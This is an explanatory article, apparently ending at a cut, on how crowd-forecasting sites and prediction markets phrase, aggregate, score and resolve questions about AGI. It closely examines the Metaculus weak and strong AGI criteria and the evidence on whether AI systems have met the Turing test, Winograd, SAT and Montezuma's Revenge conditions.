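# Crowd forecasts of AI milestones: how prediction platforms ask about AGI and how resolution criteria shape the answers

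## How do forecasting platforms and prediction markets turn a question about AI into a number?

Crowd forecasts of AI milestones are dates and probabilities that websites compile from many people's judgements or bets. The milestone that draws the most attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work a capable person can. News reports often quote these forecasts. In *Less Noise, More Truth*, the forecasting site Metaculus says its question about when AGI will arrive is one of its most cited.

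Each number starts with a written question. The question's resolution criteria determine how and on what date someone will settle it. People then forecast or trade on the answer, and a formula or market combines their forecasts or trades into a single number.

### The platforms

The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched Metaculus in 2015. Users enter probabilities instead of placing bets, and the site tracks their scores over years. They can earn leaderboard places, medals and, in some tournaments, cash prizes.

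Manifold is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. It uses play money called mana. Manifold gives every new user 1,000 mana and sells more, but nobody can turn mana into cash. Anyone can open a market there on any topic. Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange in the United States, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, use real money.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, invites panels of AI specialists and of superforecasters (people selected for an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) to answer written questions, then publishes the group's answers.

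### Writing the question

Any logged-in Metaculus user can propose a question. Moderators choose among the proposals and edit them, often heavily, before forecasting opens. They check whether readers could agree, before and after the event, on whether an outcome satisfies the terms. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, and a question about the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050 as a good one. Forecasters call replacing a loose concept with checkable conditions "operationalization". After forecasts come in, staff avoid changing the terms because a change could hurt people who forecast on the old ones. Only the resolution criteria determine how a question is settled, and the background text on the same page is just for information.

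A simple case is *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?*, by the user H559 (2023), which opened on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. About 1,200 people forecast on it. The crowd's final forecast was 14 August 2025, and the question resolved to 7 August 2025. That one-week error is weak evidence of foresight because the crowd had been updating its forecast for more than two years. The same event was also the subject of a yes/no question, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025), where the final forecast was 99.9%, the highest probability the site accepts.

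### Combining the forecasts

Metaculus calls its combined forecast the community prediction. On a yes/no question, it is a median, the middle value when the forecasts are sorted. Metaculus illustrates this with three invented users. On the first day, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. Cedar forecasts 20% on the second day, which lowers the median to Bailey's 60%. Bailey withdraws after the third day, and the community prediction drops to 50%, even though Alex and Cedar haven't changed their forecasts.

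Unlike the example, the real calculation gives more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from the oldest (1) to the newest (N), and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n before taking the median. With 100 forecasts standing, the newest has about 19 times the weight of the fiftieth and roughly 8,000 times the weight of the oldest. About √N people need to forecast or update to move the number substantially, which is about 42 people on a question with 1,800 standing forecasts.

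By default, the site withdraws a forecast after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster reaffirms it. That is under four months for a three-year question, but years for a question that runs for decades. The site also leaves bots out of the calculation by default, and it hides the community prediction at the start so that the earliest forecasts do not anchor later ones.

A median resists outliers, which matters a good deal for unlikely events. In January 2025, 113 people had forecast on the Metaculus question *Will OpenAI claim GPT-5 is AGI within 30 days after its release?* Their median forecast was 1% and their mean was 5.5%, because a minority of much higher forecasts had raised the mean without changing the median.

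Combining forecasts improves them. Metaculus reports that, in a contest with thousands of entrants, its community prediction scored in the 99.5th percentile in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a permanent 50% scores 0.25. By this measure, a more elaborate way of combining forecasts added little to the median. Until November 2024, Metaculus also computed a second figure that weighted users by a statistical model. On questions that resolved in 2021, it scored 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction.

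For a question about a date, each forecaster uses sliders to draw a curve that spreads probability over the possible dates, and may put some of it beyond the last date on the scale. Metaculus combines these curves into one community curve and takes three dates from it. The median is the date by which the crowd gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, and the lower and upper quartiles are the dates for 25% and 75%.

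On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general AI" system, with quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The crowd therefore gave a 50% chance that the system would arrive by September 2027 and a 25% chance that it would arrive after November 2029. News reports tend to quote only the median and omit the roughly three-year range between the quartiles.

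The lower quartile in that forecast was a date that had already passed. This can make sense because a date question resolves to the day the conditions were met, and administrators may work that out much later. Some forecasters may have believed that a system had already qualified, while others may not have updated an old forecast.

### How a price becomes a probability

A prediction market's number comes from the price of a contract, so traders are never asked for a probability. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and pays one dollar if some AI event happens by a set date, and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the event is 55% likely expects to get back 55 cents on average, a gain of 15 cents, and buys. Another who thinks it is 30% likely can buy the opposite contract for 60 cents and expect 70 cents back. Purchases of "yes" push its price up, and purchases of "no" push it down. If the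 price stays at 40 cents, buying on the two sides is in balance, and people read the price as a 40% chance.

The case for trusting such a price is that traders can profit when it is wrong. The *Prediction Market FAQ* on the blog Astral Codex Ten argues that either a prediction market is, over the long run, at least as good as the best available expert, or anyone can get rich by betting on the expert's numbers against it. The second situation can't last, because the bets would correct the price. But the argument needs traders who have enough money and a reason to tie it up until the question settles.

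It is also weaker where few people trade. Manifold fills orders partly through an automated market maker, a program that always offers a price, so a market displays a percentage even if hardly anybody has bet. Manifold warns that a single large bet can shift the probability when there is little money in the pool. People who stake more in a market also move the number more, whereas on Metaculus a newcomer and a veteran who forecast at the same moment count about equally.

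### Who settles the question

Resolving a question means settling it as yes, no, a date or a number, or voiding it. On Metaculus, only administrators do this. For a few questions it considers especially important, the site names in advance a person or group, called a "resolution council", whose decision is final.

Metaculus can void a question in two ways, and it doesn't score the forecasts in either case. It resolves a question as *ambiguous* when nobody can establish what happened, for example because reports conflict or a data source has disappeared. It *annuls* a question when the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them. If a laboratory reported that its system had passed a named test but outsiders gave conflicting accounts, the question would be ambiguous. If the test's owner had replaced it with a very different one, administrators would look for an equivalent and might annul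 the question if they found none. Until April 2023 the site used "ambiguous" for both situations, so an older "ambiguous" resolution could mean either.

On Manifold, the person who creates a market decides how it resolves. The founders chose this deliberately, complaining in their launch post that requiring objective criteria had pushed existing markets towards narrow questions. They gave "Will I enjoy moving to Miami" as an example of a question people should be free to ask. Moderators step in when a creator disappears or plainly gets it wrong. Under Manifold's guidance, they let a poor but defensible reading of the criteria stand. If the creator is absent and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must agree on an interpretation; otherwise they resolve the market "N/A", which cancels it and returns everyone's mana. The price on a vague question is therefore partly a forecast of how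 the market's creator will interpret it.

Kalshi settles each contract under that contract's published rules. Polymarket has holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on disputes. An anonymous commenter on Astral Codex Ten, whose friend had tried being a voter, complained that buying control of a vote costs far less than the money at stake. The account is second-hand, but the concern applies to any system in which people can buy votes.

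### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into points, and an obvious rule can reward exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but a forecast of 5% scores 0.80. Under a *proper* scoring rule, forecasters get the best average score by stating exactly what they believe.

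The Brier score is proper, and so is the logarithmic score on which Metaculus relies. The logarithmic score is ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Since it can never rise above zero on a yes/no question, which users found unintuitive, Metaculus rescales it into a "baseline score":

baseline score = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)

A forecast of 50% earns 0, and certainty in the right answer would earn 100. For a forecast of 80%, p is 0.8 if the event happens, its base-2 logarithm is about −0.32, and the score is +68. If the event doesn't happen, p is the remaining 0.2, the logarithm is about −2.32, and the score is −132. The last column below gives the average score for someone who really believes the chance is 80%.

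| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average at a true belief of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 65% | +38 | −51 | +20 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | +28 |
| 95% | +93 | −332 | +8 |
| 99% | +99 | −564 | −34 |

The two proper scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. Someone who gives 99% to an event that never happens gets a Brier score of 0.980, and someone who gives 99.9% gets 0.998, which is only slightly worse. Their logarithmic scores are further apart, at −4.6 and −6.9. Metaculus prefers the logarithmic score because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters.

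Metaculus scores date questions by the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the date the event occurred. On the GPT-5 question, a curve that peaked in early August 2025 scored better than a flat one. Metaculus also averages scores over the whole time a question is open, so a good forecast entered in the last week adds little to the forecaster's score.

### Why AGI needs written criteria

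The p in the formula is the probability given to what happened, and a contract also pays on what happened, so somebody has to be able to name the day on which AGI arrived. The loose definition makes this impossible because it doesn't specify which tasks the system must manage, how reliably, or compared with which people. Two careful observers can disagree about the same system, and a forecast of 80% then scores +68 on one reading and −132 on the other.

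Some questions resolve on whether a company says it has built AGI, rather than on whether it has. The Metaculus question on whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI gave the company 30 days after the release to do so. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* counted only statements made on release, in official posts or by key executives. Both resolved No. Neither result is strong evidence about GPT-5's abilities, since a company has commercial reasons to use or avoid the term.

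A question can instead be resolved by a measurement. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses a published standard, that AGI should match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures it with a composite score over ten equally weighted cognitive categories. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 58%, while the market's threshold is 95%. This gives traders a specific threshold to forecast, but someone still has to run the tests, and the choice of ten categories and equal weights is itself a decision about what AGI means.

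## What do the two Metaculus questions on general AI ask?

Metaculus has two questions that replace the loose idea of AGI with a list of tests. The weak AGI question (3479) opened on 18 January 2020 and is about the first "weakly general" AI system. The strong AGI question (5121) opened on 23 August 2020 and is about the first "general" AI system. By October 2026, about 1,800 people had forecast on the weak question and 1,900 on the strong one. Each question requires a single system to pass four tests, so the date depends on the test that takes longest to pass.

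### The four tests in the weak question

Anthony (2020) wrote *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* to narrow the range of expert opinion. (The username probably belongs to Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre.) The question's background text cited surveys of AI researchers whose estimates for human-level AI ran from about 2040 to well past 2100. Anthony chose tests that he thought a typical college-educated person could easily complete. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) republishes the question with its criteria as of March 2023.

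One is a Turing test, in which judges chat with a hidden person and a hidden program and try to tell which is which. The system must be able to "reliably pass" a test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for chatbots. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the 2018 final. Four judges questioned four programs, each paired with a human, in four 25-minute rounds. Each program faced 100 minutes of questioning and had to fool half the judges to win silver. The winner, Mitsuku, took only bronze, and its transcripts fell far short of the silver standard. Anthony wrote the question about four months before OpenAI described GPT-3, so Mitsuku was a fair guide to what chatbots could do at the time.

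A judge who finds a weakness can keep asking about it, which makes this format much harder than a fixed list of questions. Judges can also recognize a program when its answers show too much knowledge. Steve Worswick, who created the chatbot Mitsuku, noted that answering "no idea" when asked for the population of Norway would sound more human than giving the exact figure.

The pass mark is also a problem. If a program were so humanlike that each of the four judges could only guess, it would fool at least two of them in 11 cases out of 16, so it would still miss the silver medal about three times in ten. The criteria don't specify how often a system must succeed to pass "reliably".

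The organisers of the Loebner Prize dropped the judges in 2019 and then ended the prize, so someone has to stage a comparable test. Metaculus administrators have since interpreted the clause as requiring reasonably well-informed judges who are trying to catch the program out. They cited past Loebner judges' use of Winograd schemas, the subject of another of the four tests, to question the chatbots.

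A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that grammar alone can't resolve. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Researchers hoped such sentences would test common sense, but programs could answer some of them from word associations alone. The criteria therefore require 90% on a "robust" version, such as the WinoGrande test, or on another set where people score at least 90%. When WinoGrande came out in 2019, people scored 94% on it and the best program scored 79%.

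The mathematics test uses the SAT, an exam for applicants to American colleges. On a full mathematics section from about 2015 to 2020, the system must match the 75th percentile of that year's students, which was a score of 600 out of 800 in 2016. It must work from images of the exam pages, so it has to read print and diagrams as well as turn word problems into equations and calculate correctly. Language models in January 2020 handled only text and often failed at simple arithmetic. As the criteria stood in 2023, developers had to use fewer than ten SAT exams in training but could use any amount of other mathematics.

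The last test is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s Atari game in which the player explores an underground maze. The system must learn the game from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. Game-playing programs of the time learned mainly by trying actions at random and repeating what raised the score. Random play almost never scores in this game, because the player must first climb down ladders, avoid a skull and reach a key. DeepMind's best-known Atari program scored zero on it in 2015. By 2018 a program from OpenAI had found all 24 rooms in some runs, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play. Researchers commonly gave their programs 200 million frames per game, or about 926 hours.

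All four abilities must belong to one "unified" system. Without this condition, a developer could bundle a chatbot with a separate game-playing program and qualify. The criteria give examples of unity, such as explaining an answer to an SAT problem or naming objects on the screen during the game. Anthony added that this is not an extra test of introspection. The condition is much of the reason the question can claim to be about general ability, since a single system that did four such different things could probably do many others. It is also the hardest condition to check, because the criteria don't specify whether a language model that calls on a specialised game-playing tool counts as one system or two.

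### Settling the weak question

The weak question can resolve on a public demonstration. It can also resolve on a "confident credible statement" by developers that an existing system could pass, so nobody has to run all four tests. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, Anthony and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote.

Resolution by statement works only if a developer cares enough to make one. A company selling a coding assistant has little reason to test whether the assistant can explore a forty-year-old video game, so a system might meet the criteria for months before anyone notices.

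The date rule partly allows for this. The question resolves to the first day on which a talk, press release, paper or other public report described the system and its capabilities, even if the decision that it qualified came much later. But the rule is ambiguous when a required capability is first reported after the system itself. If a company announces a system in March and an outside researcher shows in September that it can explore all 24 rooms, the question could resolve to either date.

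Even questions about a single test have been slow to resolve. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* closed with the crowd at 60%, and Metaculus' *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT* closed at 70%. Both were still unresolved in December 2024. Administrators resolved Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) as ambiguous about a month after it opened, when only five people had forecast.

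### The strong question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has stricter criteria, with tests that at least some people can complete. A Manifold market with the same title copies the question and includes an older version of the full criteria.

The strong question's Turing test lasts two hours, and participants can send images and audio as well as text. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to do their best to expose the program. The system must pass "reliably", yet a single demonstration is enough. Metaculus administrators decide whether the test was well designed, but the criteria give no pass mark. Another Metaculus question, about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, requires at least half the judges to rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human participants (one person, if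 there are five).

For the robotics test, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4 Formula One car, or something equivalent. It gets instructions written for people, and its developers can give it any suitable robotic hardware. One success is enough here too. None of the four tests in the weak question requires a program to handle a physical object.

The knowledge test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions written by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In the older version of the criteria, the system must average 90% across the subjects and score at least 75% in each one. Random guessing scores about 25%, and GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020.

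The programming test is APPS, a collection of coding problems by Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues. The system must reach 90% "top-1 strict accuracy" on the problems at the level of a job interview. "Strict" means that a program must pass every check on a problem, and "top-1" means that the system submits one answer per problem instead of generating many and keeping the best. When APPS appeared in 2021, the models tested in its paper solved fewer than 1% of the interview problems by this measure.

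The strong question has the same requirement that the system be unified. Metaculus can settle it through a demonstration of all four abilities, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts, whichever comes first. The committee can therefore decide that a system qualifies without a demonstration or a statement from its developers, whereas in the weak question it votes only to settle disputes. The resolution date is again the date the system was first publicly described.

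*Forecasting AGI*, a February 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, judged robotics and APPS to be the tests furthest from being met. It also argued that the list is a rough proxy for AGI that can err in either direction. An AI might do every purely intellectual task a person can before any robot builds the car, or a system might pass all four tests yet be too poor at acting on its own to replace remote workers. The creator of Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried about the second possibility, particularly a rigid system that could not acquire new abilities. The market stood at 76% for "too weak", but only seven people had traded on it.

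### How the wording has changed

Despite its usual reluctance to edit open questions, Metaculus has changed the terms of both of these.

An early version of the weak question used the four tests to define "an artificial general intelligence". By March 2023 it used the same tests to define an "AI system", and its headline referred to "weakly general" AI. People who forecast on the early version were therefore forecasting the arrival of something then called AGI.

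The SAT test did become easier. In March 2023 it still limited the training data to fewer than ten SAT exams, but by 2026 Metaculus had removed that limit. It is unclear exactly when or why. Developers train large language models on huge collections of internet text, which almost certainly include many SAT exams, so the limit, taken literally, could have disqualified nearly every leading model, however good it was at mathematics. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* pointed out that nobody would exclude such questions from training just to satisfy Metaculus. Outsiders could rarely have checked whether a model met the limit either, because most developers keep their training data private.

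The older version of the strong question can't be the original. The question opened in August 2020, but Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU that September and APPS in May 2021, and the criteria describe the Ferrari kit as "circa-2021". Metaculus must have rewritten or added at least three of the four tests after the question opened.

Metaculus later relaxed the MMLU test as well. *Forecasting AGI* quoted a minimum of 75% in every subject in February 2025, but only the 90% average remains in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, which preserves the page as of 26 February 2026. A system that scored 92% in 56 subjects and 30% in the last would average 90.9%, so it would fail under the older wording and pass under the newer one. Metaculus' reason for the edit is unclear, but it may have been that a few wrong entries in one subject's answer key could hold back a capable system.

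These edits probably made the criteria more sensible, but each chart of the community prediction now combines forecasts made under different criteria. When the predicted date moves earlier, part of the change could come from an easier test, and you can't tell from the chart how much comes from people changing their minds about AI.

### Questions that depend on these two

Other Metaculus questions start from the arrival of AGI and ask what follows. casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, is about the wait for the first superintelligent AI, meaning one far beyond human ability. Barnett, in *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, is about the wait for a superintelligent "oracle", a system that only answers questions. A whole series has titles that begin "Five years after AGI". These are some of the forecasts that Metaculus showed in October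 2026:

| Subject of the question | Community prediction | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Months from weak AGI to superintelligent AI | 28.1 (quartiles 8.45 and 117) | 357 |
| Humans extinct five years after AGI | 1% | 168 |
| First AGI developed within a for-profit corporation | 87% | 129 |
| World economic growth five years after AGI | 7.41% a year | 35 |
| Share of the US population in work five years after AGI | 39.7% | 28 |

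The 28.1 months are counted from weak AGI, so the forecast depends on how weak AGI is defined. If *Montezuma's Revenge* is the last test that any system passes, because developers have no interest in it, the count starts late and the wait for superintelligence looks short. The dating rule can have the opposite effect, starting the count early and making the wait look longer. If a committee decided in mid-2027 that a system first described in January 2025 had qualified, the 28.1 months would already have passed.

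The "Five years after AGI" titles don't distinguish between weak and strong AGI, which makes them easy to misread. In October 2026 the crowd's median dates were September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for strong AGI, so five years later could mean 2032 or 2035. The share of the US population in work has been near 60% in recent years, and the forecast fall to 39.7% is more plausible if AGI includes a robot that can assemble small parts than if it means a program that passes exams and plays a video game.

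Another question, *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known*, by the user uganda, is about how many hours before the public announcement historians will say the first AGI came online. In September 2024 the median forecast was 1,207 hours (about 50 days), with a 17% chance of more than 10,000 hours (about 14 months). Only 60 people had made forecasts. If they were right, a question that resolves to the first public description would typically give a date some weeks after the system started working.

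A market can also use the name "weak AGI" without the Metaculus tests. The Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 linked to the Metaculus question and quoted its date. Some traders bet "no" because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the condition about a unified system. But the market's creator then explained that it would resolve "yes" if he thought a system qualified and most industry experts agreed. One trader asked what would happen if experts called a system weak AGI even though it couldn't beat the game. The Metaculus question would stay open in that case.

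## Have the conditions for "weakly general AI" already been met?

Most of the conditions have probably been met, but nobody has shown that one system meets all four, and Metaculus still listed the weak AGI question as open on 26 October 2026. The median forecast of September 2027 and both quartiles were the same, to the day, as in late July, so they probably include no reaction to GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that came out in September and is the strongest candidate for meeting the video-game condition.

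Under the criteria, a confident statement from OpenAI about the four tests could settle the question without anyone running them. On the day of Astra's release, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters he believed the company had reached AGI. "I think it might be about this model," he added, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra fits the definition. His remarks don't meet the criteria because they were a hedged personal opinion about AGI and didn't address the four tests.

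### The Turing test

The study people usually cite here is by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who released it in March 2025 and published it in *PNAS* in May 2026. They used a three-party test, in which a judge chats by text with two hidden participants at the same time (PsyPost, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). The judges had both conversations on a split screen and knew that one was with a person and the other with an AI (UC San Diego, *AI can seem more human than real humans*).

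*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), which reused the transcripts, describes the set-up in more detail. The 284 participants each completed eight five-minute rounds, as either the judge or the hidden human. After each round, the judge had to pick the person. Some of the AI models had instructions to play an introverted college student who was chill, nerdy and into internet culture.

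The next table gives the share of rounds in which judges picked the program over the real person. The figure for GPT-4.5 without a character comes from Particle.news' *Study Finds GPT‑4.5 Can Be Mistaken for a Human*, and the others come from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The last column converts each share into the chance of fooling at least two of four judges, assuming the judges decide independently. Fooling two of four was the silver standard at the 2018 Loebner final.

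| Program | Judges picked it as the human | Chance of fooling at least two of four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, in character | 73% | 94% |
| LLaMA 3.1, in character | 56% | 77% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | about 36% | 45% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 20% |

With these judges, GPT-4.5 in character would win silver almost every time, which is a fair reading of "reliably". But judges also preferred ELIZA, a 1960s program that matches keywords and turns the user's sentences back into questions, to a real person in nearly a quarter of rounds. Some of those people may have typed very little, or oddly, but a contest that ELIZA could win about once in four or five attempts is not demanding. The judges were undergraduates and paid online participants, hardly the well-informed judges that Metaculus administrators want. The experienced questioners at a Loebner final would surely have done better.

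Loebner judges also had more time, with rounds of 25 minutes compared with five in the main study and 15 in a separate replication. In five minutes split between two conversations, a judge can ask each participant only a handful of questions and has little chance to follow up on an odd answer. A trader on *AGI when*, a Manifold market with a Turing test of at least two hours, also objected that the study's test was too short. The trader still bought "yes", taking the result as strong evidence that AI could pass the full version then or very soon.

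The little evidence available suggests that time and expertise help judges less than one might expect. Hager and colleagues found no simple relationship between the length of a conversation and how often judges got it right. In the original exit survey, people who said they knew a lot about language models, or who used chatbots often, weren't consistently better at the task. But all of these conversations came from five-minute rounds, and using a chatbot every day is not the same as practising how to detect one. The findings weaken the case for discounting the study, but they provide little evidence about how a trained judge would do with 25 minutes.

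The AI's text did contain clues that a better judge could have found. In the sample that Hager and colleagues kept, human judges picked the right conversation 55% of the time, while GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right 89% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model acting as judge, was right 96% of the time when the AI had no character to play but only 59% when it had one. So the imitation had statistical patterns that were hard to notice by reading for meaning, and Loebner judges had no detector.

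Another objection is that a judge can ask for something that AI companies' rules forbid. A person might go along with it or make a joke, while a commercial model tends to refuse in a recognisable way. Showing too much knowledge can also give a program away, as Mitsuku's creator warned. The character instructions probably help a lot with that, since a bored student can plausibly not know the population of Norway, and GPT-4.5 was judged human twice as often when it had them. Refusals are harder for an outsider to remove. OpenAI could remove many of them for a test, which would be reasonable to allow because the condition is about what a system is able to do, but somebody would still have to test that version with judges.

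*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a newer study, suggests that the English result was not a fluke. It tested a language model in Finnish, where the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final answers were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, and the model met the preregistered pass mark. However, the sample is small enough that judges who could spot the AI two times out of three might still produce a result like this by chance.

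Two other Metaculus questions could have officially settled whether an AI had met the silver standard. Administrators voided question 8025, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as ambiguous, most likely because the last contest had taken place two years before the question opened. Today they would probably annul it instead.

Metaculus question 73, which asked whether a program would pass the "silver" Turing test by 2026, drew far more interest, with 791 forecasters. It closed before Jones and Bergen released their study, and it is unclear whether administrators have resolved it since. A "yes" resolution would be the closest thing to an official ruling that the Turing condition has been met.

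Forecasters don't seem to have treated the five-minute result as settling the question. In October 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was still May 2029. That test is harder than the silver one, so the two dates needn't match, but a gap of four years suggests that forecasters thought fooling determined judges was much harder than fooling students for five minutes.

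### Winograd schemas and the SAT

OpenAI's own results from 2020 show that GPT-3 did not meet the Winograd condition, although it is usually credited with doing so. It scored between 88% and 90% on the original Winograd schemas, but only about 78% on WinoGrande, the harder set that the criteria give as their example. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023, still below the required 90%. Specialised programs trained on WinoGrande's own practice items had passed 90% by 2022, but they weren't general-purpose chatbots and couldn't have met the other conditions.

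Current models are much more capable than GPT-4 and would very likely score above 90%. Developers have mostly stopped publishing their scores because a test on which people score 94% no longer distinguishes the leading models. Anyone with access to a current model could measure its score in an afternoon.

A model may still score well by recalling answers from its training text instead of working them out. OpenAI found 132 of the original Winograd schemas in GPT-3's training text. GPT-3 scored only slightly lower on the rest, so memory can't have accounted for much of the result. OpenAI could check this only because it had the training text, which outsiders usually lack. They could write new schemas instead, since the criteria accept any comparable set on which people score at least 90%.

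For the SAT, GPT-4 has a better claim. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that it scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section, around the 89th percentile of students. GPT-3.5, the model before it, had scored 590, just short of the 600 that marked the 75th percentile in 2016. (Some accounts describe the condition as "75%" on the SAT, which confuses a rank among students with a share of correct answers.)

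Strictly, even GPT-4's score of 700 doesn't count, because the system has to work from images of the exam pages. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the questions as text and added pictures only where a question needed one. This objection hardly matters for later models, which routinely read photographed pages.

Training data is more of a problem here than with Winograd schemas, because the criteria specify exams from about 2015 to 2020, which have been online for years with worked solutions. Metaculus has dropped its limit on SAT exams in the training data, so a model that has read every one of them can now qualify. A better test of whether a model can do the mathematics would be an exam written after its training ended. The best evidence of that kind comes from a much harder exam. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International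 Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems were new. It's hard to believe that systems of this kind would need to have seen the SAT answers to outscore three quarters of American school-leavers.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Forecasters have misjudged the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge before. The criteria link to an older question, Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017), where the estimate was June 2019 when forecasting closed in August 2018. On Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021), 35 people predicted the best score by February 2023 for a program with no built-in knowledge of the game. Their median was 1.08 million points, about 25 times the correct answer of 43,791.

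A score of 43,791 points is more than a player needs to finish the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so specialised programs could already get through the maze. The 100-hour limit and the requirement that the same system also hold a conversation and sit an exam kept the condition from being met. Few researchers had a reason to work on that combination. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), set a limit of 30 minutes and was still open in November 2025.

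*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* found that Operator, an early general-purpose OpenAI agent that controls a computer by looking at the screen, was not good at games and struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours. The article also argues that the weak AGI question had been resolved "in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and DeepMind's Atari program Agent57 appeared, and that the Montezuma condition kept it open.

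Astra is a much stronger candidate. In September 2026, Joey Krug, a technology investor, had it play *Montezuma's Revenge*, with the game paused while the model reasoned. Another user, CozyBlaze, took a similar approach to the puzzle game *Portal*. Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* that the run cost $571. Krug's run meets the condition only if it fits the phrases "all 24 rooms", "100 hours of real-time play" and "learn".

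A player can finish the first level without entering all 24 rooms, so a completed level or a high score is not enough to establish that the player entered every room. Someone has to check a recording for each room, and it is unclear whether Krug's run covered them all.

The pauses matter for the time limit because the 100 hours could be measured in two ways. If only the time when the game is moving counts, the limit is 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second, however long the model thinks in between. If wall-clock time counts, thinking uses up the limit too. A model that thinks for ten seconds before every half-second of play could make about 34,000 moves in 100 hours, which add up to less than five hours of play.

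The wording supports using the game clock. The criteria allow "the equivalent of" 100 hours, which makes sense for programs that play in an emulator at many times normal speed. Pausing is also reasonably fair, because the standard research software for Atari games waits for the program to choose each move, and the programs Anthony had in mind when he wrote the condition had the same advantage. A good player finishes the first level in well under an hour, so a model could stay within 100 hours on either clock.

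One argument against counting the run is that pausing isn't part of the "standard controls", because the original console has no pause button. Pausing also removes much of what makes the game hard for people, which is timing jumps over skulls and onto ropes. Someone who takes "real-time" to mean reacting while the game keeps moving would reject the run, however few hours it took.

"Learn" is the hardest of the three to settle. In 2020, a program started *Montezuma's Revenge* with no information about the game and improved by playing. Astra was almost certainly trained on descriptions of the game, and probably on complete walkthroughs, so it may be following directions it already has. Only OpenAI knows whether it also trained Astra on Atari games directly. If it did, the hours of play during training ought to count towards the 100. "Just visual inputs" is also in doubt, because a user can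 make the task far easier by giving the model the character's coordinates along with the picture.

Testing a model on games it can't have read about avoids much of this problem. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of new games that come without instructions. About 500 members of the public played them, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level. The baseline excludes players who gave up, so Astra was compared with people who had worked the game out. This is good evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar game quickly, which is presumably what Anthony wanted to find out. But the ARC games move one step at a time and don't test reflexes, so the results don't help settle the argument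 about pausing.

### Three out of four?

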